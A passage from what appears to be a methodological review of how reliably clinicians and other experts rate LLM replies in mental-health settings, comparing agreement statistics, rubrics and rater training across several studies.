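Llama did best on every scale except medical advice, and the therapists did worst on all six. This result applies to short forum posts, which therapists write quickly and for free, not to therapy.

Three of the alphas are above 0.80, the level Krippendorff requires for firm conclusions. That is remarkably high agreement for 100 freelancers who had never trained together. Alpha measures the reliability of a single rater's scores, so the average of five raters' scores would be more reliable, at roughly 0.96 by the Spearman-Brown formula.

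Li and colleagues describe the alphas only as ordinal alphas averaged over questions. They probably calculated one alpha for each of the 100 questions, from the 20 scores that five raters gave to four answers, and then took the mean. If so, each alpha rests on only four answers of very unequal quality. On overall quality, the average gap between Llama and the therapists was 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and a wide range of quality raises alpha just as it raises the ICC.

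The figures are therefore good evidence that professionals can tell a strong answer from a weak one when they see both together, but much weaker evidence that they could sort 100 Llama answers into better and worse, because those answers differ less from each other. A mean of 0.82 could also include some questions on which the raters hardly agreed.

The choice of raters still affected some scores. Li and colleagues examined 64 answers, each rated by at least one person from each of four experience bands. Raters with one to three years of counselling experience gave those answers an average of 3.58 for empathy, while those with more than ten years gave 2.97. That difference of 0.61 is as large as the one between GPT-4 and Gemini on the same scale. For overall quality, the four groups' averages were all between 3.30 and 3.42.

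#### Agreement on single sentences

Li and colleagues did not calculate alpha for medical advice, which raters judged with "yes", "no" or "I am not sure". They did ask raters to copy out the sentences they objected to. Raters flagged 73 sentences in GPT-4's answers as medical advice that only a licensed professional should give. Two or more of the five raters flagged just 8 of those sentences, and the other 65 were each flagged by one rater.

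Some of this disagreement comes from the task. Two raters can object to the same answer but copy out different sentences. Raters also rarely object, so their objections are less likely to overlap. Suppose five raters each said "yes" at random to 7% of GPT-4's answers. About 30% of the answers would have at least one "yes" and about 4% would have two or more, so roughly one in seven of the answers with a "yes" would have a second. Among the sentences that raters flagged, one in nine was flagged by a second rater, which is a stricter test because both had to pick the same sentence. That is probably better than chance, but much lower than the agreement on overall quality.

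The raters' comments show where they disagreed. GPT-4 told a user with obsessive-compulsive disorder that a class of antidepressants is often the first treatment for it. One rater thought this was a good suggestion as long as a professional managed the medication. Another wrote that therapists should leave the subject to doctors, or at least that the rater personally tries to. Llama told a woman whose husband talked to himself that he might be having auditory hallucinations, and one rater commented, "I don't know that I would call it advice".

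If a company deciding which sentences are safe to show users acted on every objection, it would have a long list of flagged sentences. Requiring two of five raters to object to the same sentence would shorten that list by nearly nine-tenths.

#### Five raters, one label each

A second part of CounselBench also used five professionals, but divided the answers among them. Ten of the original raters wrote 120 questions meant to provoke six specific faults, such as recommending a medication or sounding apathetic. Nine LLMs answered every question, and five other practitioners judged whether each of the 1,080 answers had the fault its question was meant to provoke. Each practitioner labelled 216 answers, so every answer had one label.

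Agreement among the five therefore cannot be calculated. GPT-5 suggested a specific therapy technique in 85% of the 20 answers that tested for this. A stricter or more lenient labeller could have changed that rate, but the size of the change can't be estimated from the data. Comparisons between the nine LLMs are safer, because the work was divided so that practitioners labelled answers from all of them. Each part of the project involved five mental health professionals, but only in the first part did all five give opinions on the same item.

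### Seven chatbots and five clinical psychologists

Tan, Cervin and colleagues (2025) also used five raters in *AI meets psychology* and got almost the opposite result. The team, led from the University of Waikato in New Zealand, gave seven LLMs three cases from textbooks and journals: a woman with depressive symptoms, a man with social anxiety, and a person whose work and marriage had led to burnout. Each LLM answered 12 prompts per case, on tasks such as explaining the client's problems, planning treatment and acting out a first session, which produced 252 responses in total. Five clinical psychologists, with an average of 7.3 years of experience, scored each response from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (very appropriate) without knowing which LLM had written it.

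The ICC(2,1) was 0.023 (95% confidence interval −0.003 to 0.054), so about 2% of the variance in single scores came from differences between the responses. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of all five psychologists has a reliability of about 0.11, and the top of the confidence interval gives only 0.22. A reliability of 0.80 would require about 170 psychologists.

This is partly because some psychologists scored more harshly than others, with significant differences between raters on all 12 prompts. A consistency ICC would show how much these differences contributed. The responses may also have been too similar to tell apart. The seven LLMs' overall mean scores ranged from 2.74 to 2.88, a spread of 0.14 points, compared with 1.69 in CounselBench. The psychologists commented that many responses followed the same generic treatment plan.

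Tan and colleagues found no significant difference between the LLMs on any prompt, but their statistical test made one harder to find. They used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which treats the scores for each LLM as if they came from a separate group of raters. Because the same five people rated every LLM, a different test could have adjusted for how harshly each person rated, which the Kruskal-Wallis test counts as noise. However, the mean scores were so close that a better test might also have found no significant difference.

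The psychologists did distinguish between tasks, scoring every LLM higher for recommending a session length (means from 2.93 to 3.27) than for acting out a first session (2.13 to 2.60). Each task received 105 scores (five raters, three cases and seven LLMs), so averaging removed much of the noise in single scores. The psychologists also agreed more in their written comments on the first session than in their scores. They criticised the LLMs for leaving out consent and risk assessment, which are standard parts of a first appointment.

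It is reasonable to conclude from this study that all seven LLMs were bad at opening a course of therapy. Microsoft Copilot had the highest mean, 3.47 for its views on setting goals, but the finer rankings deserve little weight because, at this level of reliability, another five psychologists could easily have put a different LLM first.

### Fifteen experts in Japan

A larger panel's average rating can be fairly stable even when its members don't agree much with each other. For *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts to rate 18 complete Japanese-language counselling sessions in which LLMs played both the counsellor and the client. The panel included psychologists, doctors, nurses, social workers and career counsellors. Eleven had at least ten years of counselling experience, and some were co-authors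 of the study.

The sessions came from three versions of an AI counsellor, each with the same six client profiles. The first was GPT-4 Turbo with minimal instructions. The second was the same model with a structured procedure that, among other things, told it to reflect the client's statements back twice before asking a question. The third was Claude 3 Opus with that procedure. Experts rated the sessions in sets of three, one from each version, and each session had 8 to 10 raters.

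Four of the five rating scales came from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. They covered empathy, partnership with the client, "cultivating change talk" (drawing out the client's reasons for changing) and "softening sustain talk" (responding well to the client's reasons for staying the same). The fifth covered overall quality.

ICC(2,1) was between 0.20 and 0.26 on four of the scales and 0.03 on softening sustain talk. The last figure may be so low because the simulated clients showed little resistance, so the counsellor had few chances to display the skill and the experts had little to rate. Experts gave the clients a mean of 4.65 out of 10 for naturalness.

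The study also reports reliabilities for the averaged scores of 0.79 to 0.84 on the four better scales and 0.30 on softening sustain talk. These values fit an average over 15 raters, for which the Spearman-Brown formula turns single-rater reliabilities of 0.20 and 0.26 into 0.79 and 0.84. But no session had 15 raters. With the median of nine, the formula gives about 0.69 to 0.76 for those four scales and 0.22 for softening sustain talk. Kiuchi and colleagues warn that their averaged values do not directly estimate the reliability of the session means. On Cicchetti's scale, the correction moves most of the range from "excellent" to "good", which is still respectable given the low agreement between individual experts.

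Kiuchi and colleagues chose not to hold a calibration exercise. Full training for raters of motivational interviewing takes around 40 hours, and they doubted that researchers could assemble such a team for every new study. They relied on having several experts instead of training them, and this worked reasonably well for comparing versions of the counsellor. When they compared each expert's scores within a set of three sessions, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.80 points higher on overall quality with the structured procedure than without it (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.16). On softening sustain talk, the difference was 0.24 (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.73).

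The way the versions were labelled may have helped the panel to agree. Experts knew the three versions only as Moon, Star and Sun, but each name stood for the same version throughout, so an expert who found Moon weak in one set could have expected it to be weak in the next.

### Preferences, techniques and facts

Reported agreement has also varied widely with what panels had to judge. *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (Sinha, Guttal and colleagues, 2026) measured reviewers' preferences in a study of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people to examine and change unhelpful thoughts. For each turn of a simulated conversation, an LLM wrote three candidate replies. One validated the user's feelings, one asked questions to help the user test a belief, and one offered another way to see the situation. The LLM then picked one, and eight reviewers decided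 whether to keep that choice, replace it with one of the other replies, or reject them all.

Fleiss' kappa was 0.10, 0.12 and 0.02 for the three LLMs in the study, so agreement was close to chance. Sinha and colleagues conclude that judging the right therapeutic response is inherently subjective. They may be right, but their evidence is weak. Each kappa comes from one ten-turn conversation. The reviewers included three graduate students, two people from industry and a professor with a background in computer science, so not all of them were clinicians. And if two of the candidate replies were about equally good, reviewers who agreed on that would still have had to pick one, more or less by taste.

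The same reviewers rated how strongly each technique appeared in a reply, with alpha ranging from −0.01 to 0.43. For two of the three LLMs, agreement was lowest on validation. Most replies from those two contained a lot of validation, so the reviewers had less variation to detect.

Five licensed psychologists agreed much better in *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026), a study from the digital health company Sword Health. They labelled what the therapist was doing in each turn, using a list of ten "moves" such as inquiry, interpretation and goal setting, and did not rate quality. All five had doctorates and more than six years of independent practice. None had helped design the list, but each received a guide with definitions, examples and advice on telling similar moves apart.

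A turn could have several labels, so Baldo and colleagues used a version of alpha that gives credit for partial overlap. If one psychologist labels a turn "inquiry" and another labels it "inquiry" and "interpretation", they share one of the two labels used, so their disagreement is one half. On 868 turns from 19 sessions with human therapists, the mean alpha over the ten pairs of psychologists was 0.63, and every pair was between 0.59 and 0.66. The psychologists also labelled two sets of transcripts that involved LLMs. In the fully synthetic set, LLMs played both therapist and patient, and Baldo and colleagues report that overall agreement was generally consistent with the result for human sessions.

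The narrow range shows that no single psychologist was dragging the average down. The moves differed far more than the people did:

| Move | Times labelled | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 1,472 | 0.71 |
| Shared understanding | 1,286 | 0.65 |
| Skill building | 79 | 0.59 |
| Action planning | 142 | 0.59 |
| Psychoeducation | 34 | 0.58 |
| Goal setting | 60 | 0.58 |
| Interpretation | 176 | 0.45 |
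| Challenge | 66 | 0.34 |
| Process alignment | 9 | 0.33 |
| Supporting change | 47 | 0.19 |

Psychoeducation, which means explaining a fact or theory to the client, was rarer than challenge or supporting change but had a much higher alpha. Rare labels tend to have low alphas, so rarity can't fully explain the differences between labels. The psychologists had to infer what the therapist was trying to do to decide whether a question challenged a rigid belief or merely asked about it, whereas anyone reading a transcript can see a therapist explain how avoidance keeps fear going.

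Agreement was higher again in a related field where the questions had accepted answers. In *Toward safer digital sexual health communication*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 30 questions about sexually transmitted infections, such as how long chlamydia takes to clear up, to three LLMs, twice each. Two specialist doctors rated the 180 answers, and their ICC(2,1) was between 0.79 and 0.95 across six scales. The researchers left out questions that required judgement about an individual patient, and they gave the doctors reference points for every question, based on US treatment guidelines.

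The doctors also agreed well on whether the answer used respectful, non-judgemental language, so factual content is probably not the only reason for the high figures. This was one of the six scales, and it is closer to what counselling panels rate. The doctors had a description of every score level and examples of stigmatising and respectful wording. But there were only two doctors, which allows just one comparison of how strictly raters score. If these two happened to be equally strict, the ICC is a poor guide to how a third doctor would score.

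These results cannot be used to rank the panels, because the raters had different tasks and the answers varied in quality far more in CounselBench than in the Waikato study. Trained panels can also have low agreement. Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists had alphas below zero on four of eight scales. The coefficients below work differently, but all of them describe agreement between individual raters rather than the reliability of a panel's average.

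| Study | Raters | Items | Coefficient | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 doctors | 180 answers about sexual health | ICC(2,1) | 0.79 to 0.95 |
| Li and colleagues | 100 professionals, 5 per answer | 400 answers to forum questions | Ordinal alpha, averaged over questions | 0.72 to 0.83 |
| Baldo and colleagues | 5 psychologists | 868 therapist turns, labelled by technique | Alpha with credit for overlap, averaged over pairs | 0.63 |
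| Kiuchi and colleagues | 15 experts, 8 to 10 per session | 18 simulated sessions | ICC(2,1) | 0.20 to 0.26 on four scales, 0.03 on one |
| Sinha and colleagues, strength of each technique | 8 reviewers, not all clinicians | Turns from 3 simulated conversations | Ordinal alpha | −0.01 to 0.43 |
| Sinha and colleagues, preferred reply | The same 8 reviewers | The same turns | Fleiss' kappa | 0.02 to 0.12 |
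| Tan and colleagues | 5 clinical psychologists | 252 responses to therapy tasks | ICC(2,1) | 0.02 |

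## Why experts disagree, and what rubrics and training change

Reliability coefficients measure how much raters disagree but don't explain why. Depending on the cause, researchers may need to retrain the raters, rewrite the rubric, adjust the scores or accept that clinicians hold different views.

### Four sources of disagreement

Suppose one clinician gives the invented reply, which did not ask about suicidal thoughts, a 4 for safety and another gives it a 2. Any of these could be the reason:

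| Source | What happened | Pattern in the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The first clinician read quickly and missed the phrase | No steady direction; the same clinician might well give a different score on another day |
| Severity | The second clinician scores almost everything lower than colleagues do | About the same gap on every reply, with the replies in the same order |
| Reading of the rubric | The first clinician takes "safety" to mean that a reply contains nothing harmful; the second thinks it includes checking for danger | A steady gap on one scale or one kind of reply, which closes once the rubric settles the point |
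| Clinical standard | The second clinician believes a chatbot should always ask about suicide at such a moment; the first believes a blunt question this early may drive the user away | A steady gap on one kind of reply, which lasts as long as raters use their own judgement |

Researchers can measure slips by having raters score some replies twice, and severity by comparing each rater's average. Different readings of the rubric and different standards are much harder to tell apart because they can produce the same scores. One test is to make the disputed point explicit in the rubric and ask the raters to score again. If they had only read the rubric differently, the disagreement should disappear. A clinician with a different standard may follow the new wording but will still think it is wrong.

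### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues argue that experts disagree mainly because their clinical standards differ. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages about problems ranging from suicidal thoughts and psychosis to ADHD. After their 90-minute calibration, the three psychiatrists, who had 4, 13 and 8 years of clinical experience, scored each reply independently without knowing which LLM wrote it.

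| Scale | Mean, rater A | Mean, rater B | Mean, rater C | ICC(2,1) | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 | −0.024 |
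| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 | 0.209 |

Every ICC(2,1) is poor on Cicchetti's scale. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raises the ICCs to between 0.223 and 0.556, still below "good" on every scale.

In the rubric, 5 is the safest score on both harm scales. For severity of harm, 5 means "no foreseeable harm" and 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely. The methods section also describes 5 as the best score on every scale. But in their results, Jafari and colleagues treat higher harm scores as meaning more harm, and they conclude that rater C found the replies more dangerous and less helpful than the other raters did. The psychiatrists almost certainly followed the rubric, because its descriptions appeared beside every reply they scored.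 If 5 had meant the most harm, all three would have been calling the typical reply from a leading LLM extremely dangerous. So rater C judged the replies to be safer than the other two did, but gave them the lowest scores for boundaries and empathy.

The three psychiatrists disagreed about which replies were riskier partly because few of the replies were very risky. Their averages on the two harm scales run from 3.94 to 4.78, and a severity score of 4 describes minor omissions that are very unlikely to hurt anyone. All three therefore thought the typical reply carried little risk.

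Experts disagreed most about psychosis and suicide. Their ratings differed from the panel's mean by an average of 0.602 points for replies that might reinforce hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, at 0.137 points (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256). More worrying, seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm, and ratings of the most disputed of these differed from the mean by an average of 1.14 points.

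Scores were most lopsided on the boundaries scale, which measures how clearly a reply states the chatbot's limits and advises professional help. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies (92%) a 2, while rater A used scores of 3, 4 and 5.

After the scoring, Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Rater A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and did not penalise replies for missing a chance to do more. Rater B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and regarded a safe but cold reply as a failure. Rater C emphasised culture and how little a chatbot knows about a user's circumstances, so C gave high marks for boundaries only when a reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied with a reply's boundaries if it did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

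### Is the disagreement principled?

The argument that Jafari and colleagues build on these results has four steps:

1. The psychiatrists' differences are steady, not random.
2. The differences express coherent clinical philosophies.
3. Averaging across philosophies produces a standard that nobody holds.
4. More raters, longer calibration or adjudication, in which the raters or a supervisor settle disputed scores, will therefore not solve the problem.

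#### Are the differences steady?

Some raters are clearly more lenient than others. Rater A scored higher than rater C in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%. A steady difference like this is the easiest kind to correct. On boundaries, A averaged 3.82, C averaged 2.13 and the whole panel averaged 3.16. If A gives a reply 4 and C gives it 2, A's score is only 0.18 above A's average and C's is 0.13 below C's. Shifting both raters' averages to 3.16 turns the scores into 3.34 and 3.03, which shrinks the gap from 2 points to 0.31.

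Many-facet Rasch models, which the psychometrician John Michael Linacre developed in the 1980s, make this kind of correction more rigorously. They assume that, for each score k above the lowest,

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality of the reply − difficulty of the scale − severity of the rater − difficulty of step k

where P(k) is the probability that the rater gives the score k. Researchers estimate all the terms together from the full set of scores. They can then compare replies that different people rated, as long as the raters' assignments overlap.

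The basic model gives each rater a single severity, which would fit these psychiatrists badly. Rater C scored 1.69 points below rater A on boundaries but 0.41 points above A on severity of harm. Estimating severity separately for each scale would fix this, but it would recover little information from C's boundaries scores because nearly all of them are the same. A statistical model also can't determine whose severity a company should use as its pass mark.

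Severity matters more on some scales than on others. A rough calculation from the published averages and score distributions suggests that it accounts for more than half of the variance on boundaries. Removing it would raise the ICC there from 0.09 to between 0.2 and 0.35, which is still poor. On active listening, the three psychiatrists' averages were within 0.4 points of each other but the ICC was only 0.295, so most of the disagreement must have another cause. Slips could explain some of it. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how consistent each psychiatrist was, because nobody scored the same reply twice.

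They also interpret the negative alpha on boundaries as a sign that some raters scored low when others scored high. As evidence of systematic disagreement, they note that when A gave a 4, C gave the same reply a 2 in 96% of cases. But C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies, so we would expect about 92% even if their scores were unrelated. A and C scored at very different levels, but these figures don't show that they ranked the replies in opposite orders.

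#### Do they express clinical philosophies?

The interviews are good evidence that the psychiatrists had different standards on boundaries, because C described a rule and C's scores followed it. They are weaker evidence elsewhere, because the psychiatrists explained themselves after they had finished scoring, and people can usually find a sensible rationale for a habit. Their philosophies also predict the scores poorly. B was stricter than A on both harm scales, even though A was the one who put safety first. Jafari and colleagues see C's scores as coherent partly because C seemed to find the replies more harmful as well as less adequate, but that reasoning fails if 5 was the safest score.

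Three psychiatrists cannot represent three schools of thought, and because they also differed in specialty and experience, we can't tell which difference explains their disagreement. A and B even listed the same theoretical orientation. A better test would recruit several clinicians for each philosophy and have them declare it before they saw any replies. If philosophy explains the disagreement, clinicians who share one should agree with each other more than with the rest.

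Even the dispute over boundaries may come largely from the rubric. A score of 2 was for a reply that had no disclaimer and "oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans". To score 4, a reply had to state the chatbot's role clearly and recommend professional care when warranted. Many replies presumably didn't mention that they came from an AI, made no diagnosis and suggested seeing a professional, so they met half of each description. C gave more weight to the missing disclaimer, and A to the referral.

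The researchers could have split this scale into separate questions, such as whether the reply states that it comes from an AI and whether it offers a diagnosis. The answers are largely factual, and A and C would probably agree on nearly all of them. They would still disagree about whether every reply needs a disclaimer, but researchers can decide that once and publish the decision, instead of leaving each rater to decide it 360 times.

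#### Does averaging produce a standard nobody holds?

Averaging experts' scores can misdescribe a reply. If expert A gives a reply 4 for boundaries and expert C gives it 2, the mean is 3, the rubric's score for a reply with a partial disclaimer such as "I'm not a doctor", but the reply may contain no disclaimer at all. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging is a policy choice and not a neutral calculation. They are right when the question is whether one reply meets a standard.

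The objection is weaker when researchers are asking which chatbot is better, because a rater's severity affects both equally. The average would mislead only if A and C preferred different chatbots, which researchers can check by comparing each rater's scores for the two.

#### Would more raters or adjudication help?

More raters would show how common each view is, though they would not make A and C agree. With only three raters, we can't tell whether C is an outlier or holds a view shared by a third of the profession.

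Jafari and colleagues doubt that calibration or adjudication would help, partly because the psychiatrists in their study had already calibrated. They warn that longer discussion might only make raters conform. They also believe that adjudication presupposes a correct answer that may not exist (rater B said, "There's no blood test for a good response") and that it would force someone to abandon a defensible philosophy.

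The warning about conformity is fair, since raters who talk long enough may come to share a mistake. But 90 minutes for eight scales is only about 11 minutes per scale, including practice, and the meaning of the boundaries scale was still unsettled afterwards. The lack of a correct answer means that somebody has to justify the rule, but clinicians can still follow it even if they disagree with it.

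Jafari and colleagues describe their study as an existence proof and call for replication. It shows that certified psychiatrists can disagree badly about AI replies after a short calibration. A more explicit rubric or longer training might reduce the disagreement, but the researchers did not try either.

Jafari and colleagues make recommendations that are useful whichever explanation of the disagreement is right. They want researchers to report reliability in every study and to average scores only on scales where raters agree well enough. On contested scales, they want raters to declare their clinical framework in advance and researchers to keep the scores for each framework separate. They also want companies to disclose which perspectives shaped a system and, for a specialised service such as a crisis line, to give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits it. Finally, they recommend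 treating strong disagreement as a signal for more cautious behaviour or human review. Rating mistakes can also cause strong disagreement, so it makes sense to have the raters recheck a disputed reply first.

### Six clinicians and a checklist

The clinicians who tested VERA-MH also judged how chatbots handle suicide risk, but they agreed far more often. Bentley and colleagues ran 30 simulated conversations with each of three chatbots, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The six raters had 8 to 21 years of clinical experience. After training and calibration, they worked independently, without knowing which chatbot was in each conversation. They judged whether the chatbot detected possible risk, confirmed it with a question, guided the user to human care, was supportive and kept to appropriate boundaries for an AI. The researchers calculated agreement after every 30 conversations and gave the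 raters general feedback.

Overall alpha was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82). Three clinicians rated each of the 90 conversations, making five judgements per conversation, which gives 450 judgements and 1,350 pairs of ratings to compare. The clinicians disagreed in 229 of these pairs, so percent agreement was 83%. Chance agreement would be about 28%, given how often they used each category. All three clinicians chose the same category for 336 of the 450 judgements (75%).

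When the clinicians disagreed, they often disagreed completely. In 63 of the 229 disagreements (27.5%), one clinician chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm". That was more common than a split between "best practice" and the neighbouring category, "suboptimal", which occurred 51 times. On an ordinary quality scale, small disagreements should outnumber large ones.

Large disagreements probably arise because the worst behaviour a rater finds determines the category. A chatbot may ask about suicidal thoughts only once in a 20-turn conversation. A rater who overlooks the question will record "high potential for harm" where a colleague records "best practice". Categories based on observable behaviour leave much less room for opinion, but they also turn small oversights into large disagreements. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a difference on one item can produce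 opposite ratings, and that this may undermine the rubric's validity. Disagreement was particularly high, at 34%, on guiding users to human care. That dimension has a long list of requirements, including crisis lines, professional care, trusted people and barriers to seeking help.

The pattern of split votes fits slips or individual readings of the rubric better than a divide between the professions. On 113 judgements, two clinicians chose one category and the third chose another. If the professions held different standards, the two counsellors or therapists in each trio would often have outvoted the psychologist. They did so only 7 times, compared with about 38 expected by chance.

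### Why the two studies differ

| | Three psychiatrists | VERA-MH clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 360 single replies | 90 conversations |
| Ratings | Eight scales from 1 to 5 | Five dimensions, each with four categories tied to behaviour |
| Preparation | 90-minute calibration | Training and calibration, then feedback between batches |
| Alpha on each scale | −0.203 to 0.209 | Varied, with wide confidence intervals |
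| Alpha with all scales pooled | 0.147 | 0.77 |

The type of scale probably explains much of the gap. *VERA-MH* (2026), a separate description of the rubric, explains that it covers safety, not how effective a conversation is as treatment. Raters mostly record whether a chatbot did particular things, and the rubric settles some of the questions that divided the psychiatrists. For example, a chatbot that fails to remind users that it is an AI is rated "suboptimal". Raters A and C could have applied that rule even if they disagreed about whether it was a good one.

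An earlier trial of VERA-MH supports this explanation. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025) report in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* that 15 clinicians used a previous version of the rubric after limited training. Pairs of clinicians gave the same conversation the same rating 43% of the time. They chose "best practice" for 46% of ratings and the most severe category for 7%. If most of the remaining ratings were in the middle category, chance agreement was probably near 40%, and the clinicians barely exceeded it.

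Belli and colleagues blamed limited training and unclear distinctions between categories for the low agreement, and planned to improve both. In the later study, percent agreement was 83%. The raters and conversations had also changed, so comparing the two rounds can't separate the effects of the rubric and the training. The rounds do show that very low agreement on suicide risk in one round need not recur in the next.

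Pooling the dimensions into one coefficient also raised the VERA-MH figure. Suppose two raters choose at random between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", picking the first 90% of the time on one dimension and the second 90% of the time on another. They will agree 82% of the time on each dimension, which is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is 0 on both. If researchers pool the two dimensions, each category makes up half of the ratings and expected chance agreement falls to 50%. Kappa rises to (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.64, even though the raters did not distinguish between conversations.

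VERA-MH's dimensions do differ in this way. More than half of the ratings for confirming risk were "high potential for harm", compared with 1.5% for detecting it. Pooling also raises the psychiatrists' alpha, from an average of 0.03 across the eight separate alphas to 0.147. But pooling can't explain most of the difference between the studies, because the two pooled alphas still differ by more than 0.6.

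The range of quality was also wider in the VERA-MH study. Its clinicians rated 31% of conversations "best practice", 34% "suboptimal" and 24% "high potential for harm", whereas many of the psychiatrists' scores were near the top of the scale. Good and bad conversations are easier to tell apart than 360 fairly safe replies. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) deliberately created a wide range for a check by two clinically trained annotators, by including replies with both low and high scores on one of its measures.

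Feedback between batches does not explain the high agreement. Alpha was already 0.81 for the first 30 conversations, which the clinicians rated before receiving any feedback, and 0.77 over all 90. Feedback may have stopped the raters from drifting apart, but there was no comparison group without feedback to test this.

Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians' shared employer could have inflated agreement, but its effect can't be judged from these data. The researchers also had a stake in the result because they all held equity in the company. A useful follow-up would recruit clinicians from several employers and have them rate the same conversations twice, once with the VERA-MH form and once on five-point scales, to test the effects of employer and scale type separately.

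### How much training is enough

Researchers who study human therapists train raters for much longer than 90 minutes. Coders of motivational interviewing receive about 40 hours of training in applying an established manual to real sessions, yet earlier studies that Kiuchi and colleagues cite still found only fair agreement on some scales. A short calibration on a new rubric therefore can't be expected to produce high agreement, and its failure to do so is weak evidence that clinicians hold irreconcilable views.

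Raters can also agree less in the formal rating than they did in practice. Zhong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions*, had two doctoral candidates and a master's student in clinical psychology score chatbot replies on six five-point scales. The raters practised on 50 dialogues until their Fleiss' kappa reached 0.75. In the formal rating, their kappa averaged 0.61.

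The raters may have applied the standards less carefully once practice ended, or found the new dialogues harder. But some decline is likely even if nothing changes, because practice stopped as soon as kappa was high enough. Suppose the raters' true kappa is 0.65 and the estimate from each practice round has a standard error of 0.08. About one round in ten will reach 0.75 by luck, and there is a more than 40% chance that at least one of five will. Researchers can therefore reasonably require a certain practice score before starting a study, but they should report reliability from the formal ratings, as this study does.

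Zhong and colleagues obtained higher agreement when three experts labelled what the help-seekers had said. The experts trained on 100 samples and refined the manual until kappa reached at least 0.70. On the full dataset, kappa was 0.73 for the type of distorted thinking, 0.78 for its intensity and 0.85 for the level of risk. The instructions for risk were especially firm, with any sign of self-harm counting as high risk. Labelling what a person said may also be easier than judging how good a reply is. However, the researchers removed samples on which the experts could not reach consensus, which would have raised these figures if kappa was calculated afterwards.

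A senior supervisor adjudicated the disagreements that remained. This gives every item a final label, but the label is only as reliable as the supervisor's judgement. Adjudication is most useful for slips, because a rater who overlooked a sentence will usually accept the correction. When clinicians hold different standards, the result may depend on who is most senior or most persuasive. Researchers therefore need to keep the independent scores and calculate agreement from them.

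Training can also raise agreement by helping researchers select raters. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) reports 40 hours of calibration for experts and 15 hours of training for reviewers. The three experts who had written the coding scheme agreed on a set of reference answers. Seven reviewers coded the same material, and the researchers kept six of them. Kappa among the six ranged from 0.62 to 0.72 for LLM replies, and they matched the experts' answers 72% to 82% of the time.

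Dropping a careless reviewer improves a panel, but if the reviewer instead holds a minority view, dropping them also raises agreement only by hiding the disagreement. If Jafari and colleagues had chosen their psychiatrists by how well they agreed, rater C would have been the most likely to be dropped. The other two gave average scores of 3.82 and 3.54 on boundaries, so readers would have seen little sign that some psychiatrists think a chatbot must tell users it is an AI.

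## How many raters and responses a conclusion needs

The Japanese panel gave 162 ratings on each scale, but these covered only 18 sessions. Kiuchi and colleagues therefore describe them as repeated ratings of the same sessions. More ratings of those sessions could only have refined what the experts already knew about the AI counsellors, so they would have needed more sessions to learn something new.

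Ratings of one session tend to resemble each other, so each extra one adds less information than a rating of a fresh session. For an average score, the loss is easy to calculate:

effective number of ratings = total ratings / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of ratings per session and ρ is the correlation between two ratings of the same session. With nine ratings per session and a ρ of 0.25, close to the panel's single-rater reliability on most scales, 162 ratings are worth 162 / (1 + 8 × 0.25), or 54. If the experts had agreed perfectly, ρ would be 1 and the ratings would be worth 18.

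Researchers who treat related data points as independent get standard errors that are too small. (A standard error is the typical distance between a study's estimate and the value it would find with unlimited data.) *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calculates standard errors both ways for popular LLM tests whose questions come in related groups. Accounting for the groups could more than triple the standard error.

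### What a study is a sample of

Ratings also cluster by rater, because one clinician's scores share that clinician's habits. Whether this matters depends on what the researchers want to conclude. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, call a factor random if the people or materials in the study stand for others that researchers could have used. A factor is fixed if the conclusion covers only the ones they did use. A rating study involves at least three such choices:

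- **Raters.** A company that has adopted its own clinical team's judgement as its standard can treat the team as fixed. A study that says "clinicians preferred chatbot A" is talking about clinicians at large, so its raters are a sample.
- **Prompts.** The 90 conversations in the VERA-MH study came from ten user profiles. They support conclusions about those ten imaginary people more firmly than about everyone who might mention suicide to a chatbot.
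- **Replies.** Most studies collect one reply to each prompt, although replies vary, so a score for that reply is only partly a score for the system.

Kiuchi and colleagues are unusually clear that their conclusions cover how the panel rated these sessions, not how the same AI counsellors would do on average if someone ran the sessions again.

Narrowing the sample makes results more precise but limits what they apply to. A study that uses only messages about exam stress will find less variation between prompts than one that also includes psychosis and bereavement, but it provides little evidence about those two topics.

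### The variance of a difference

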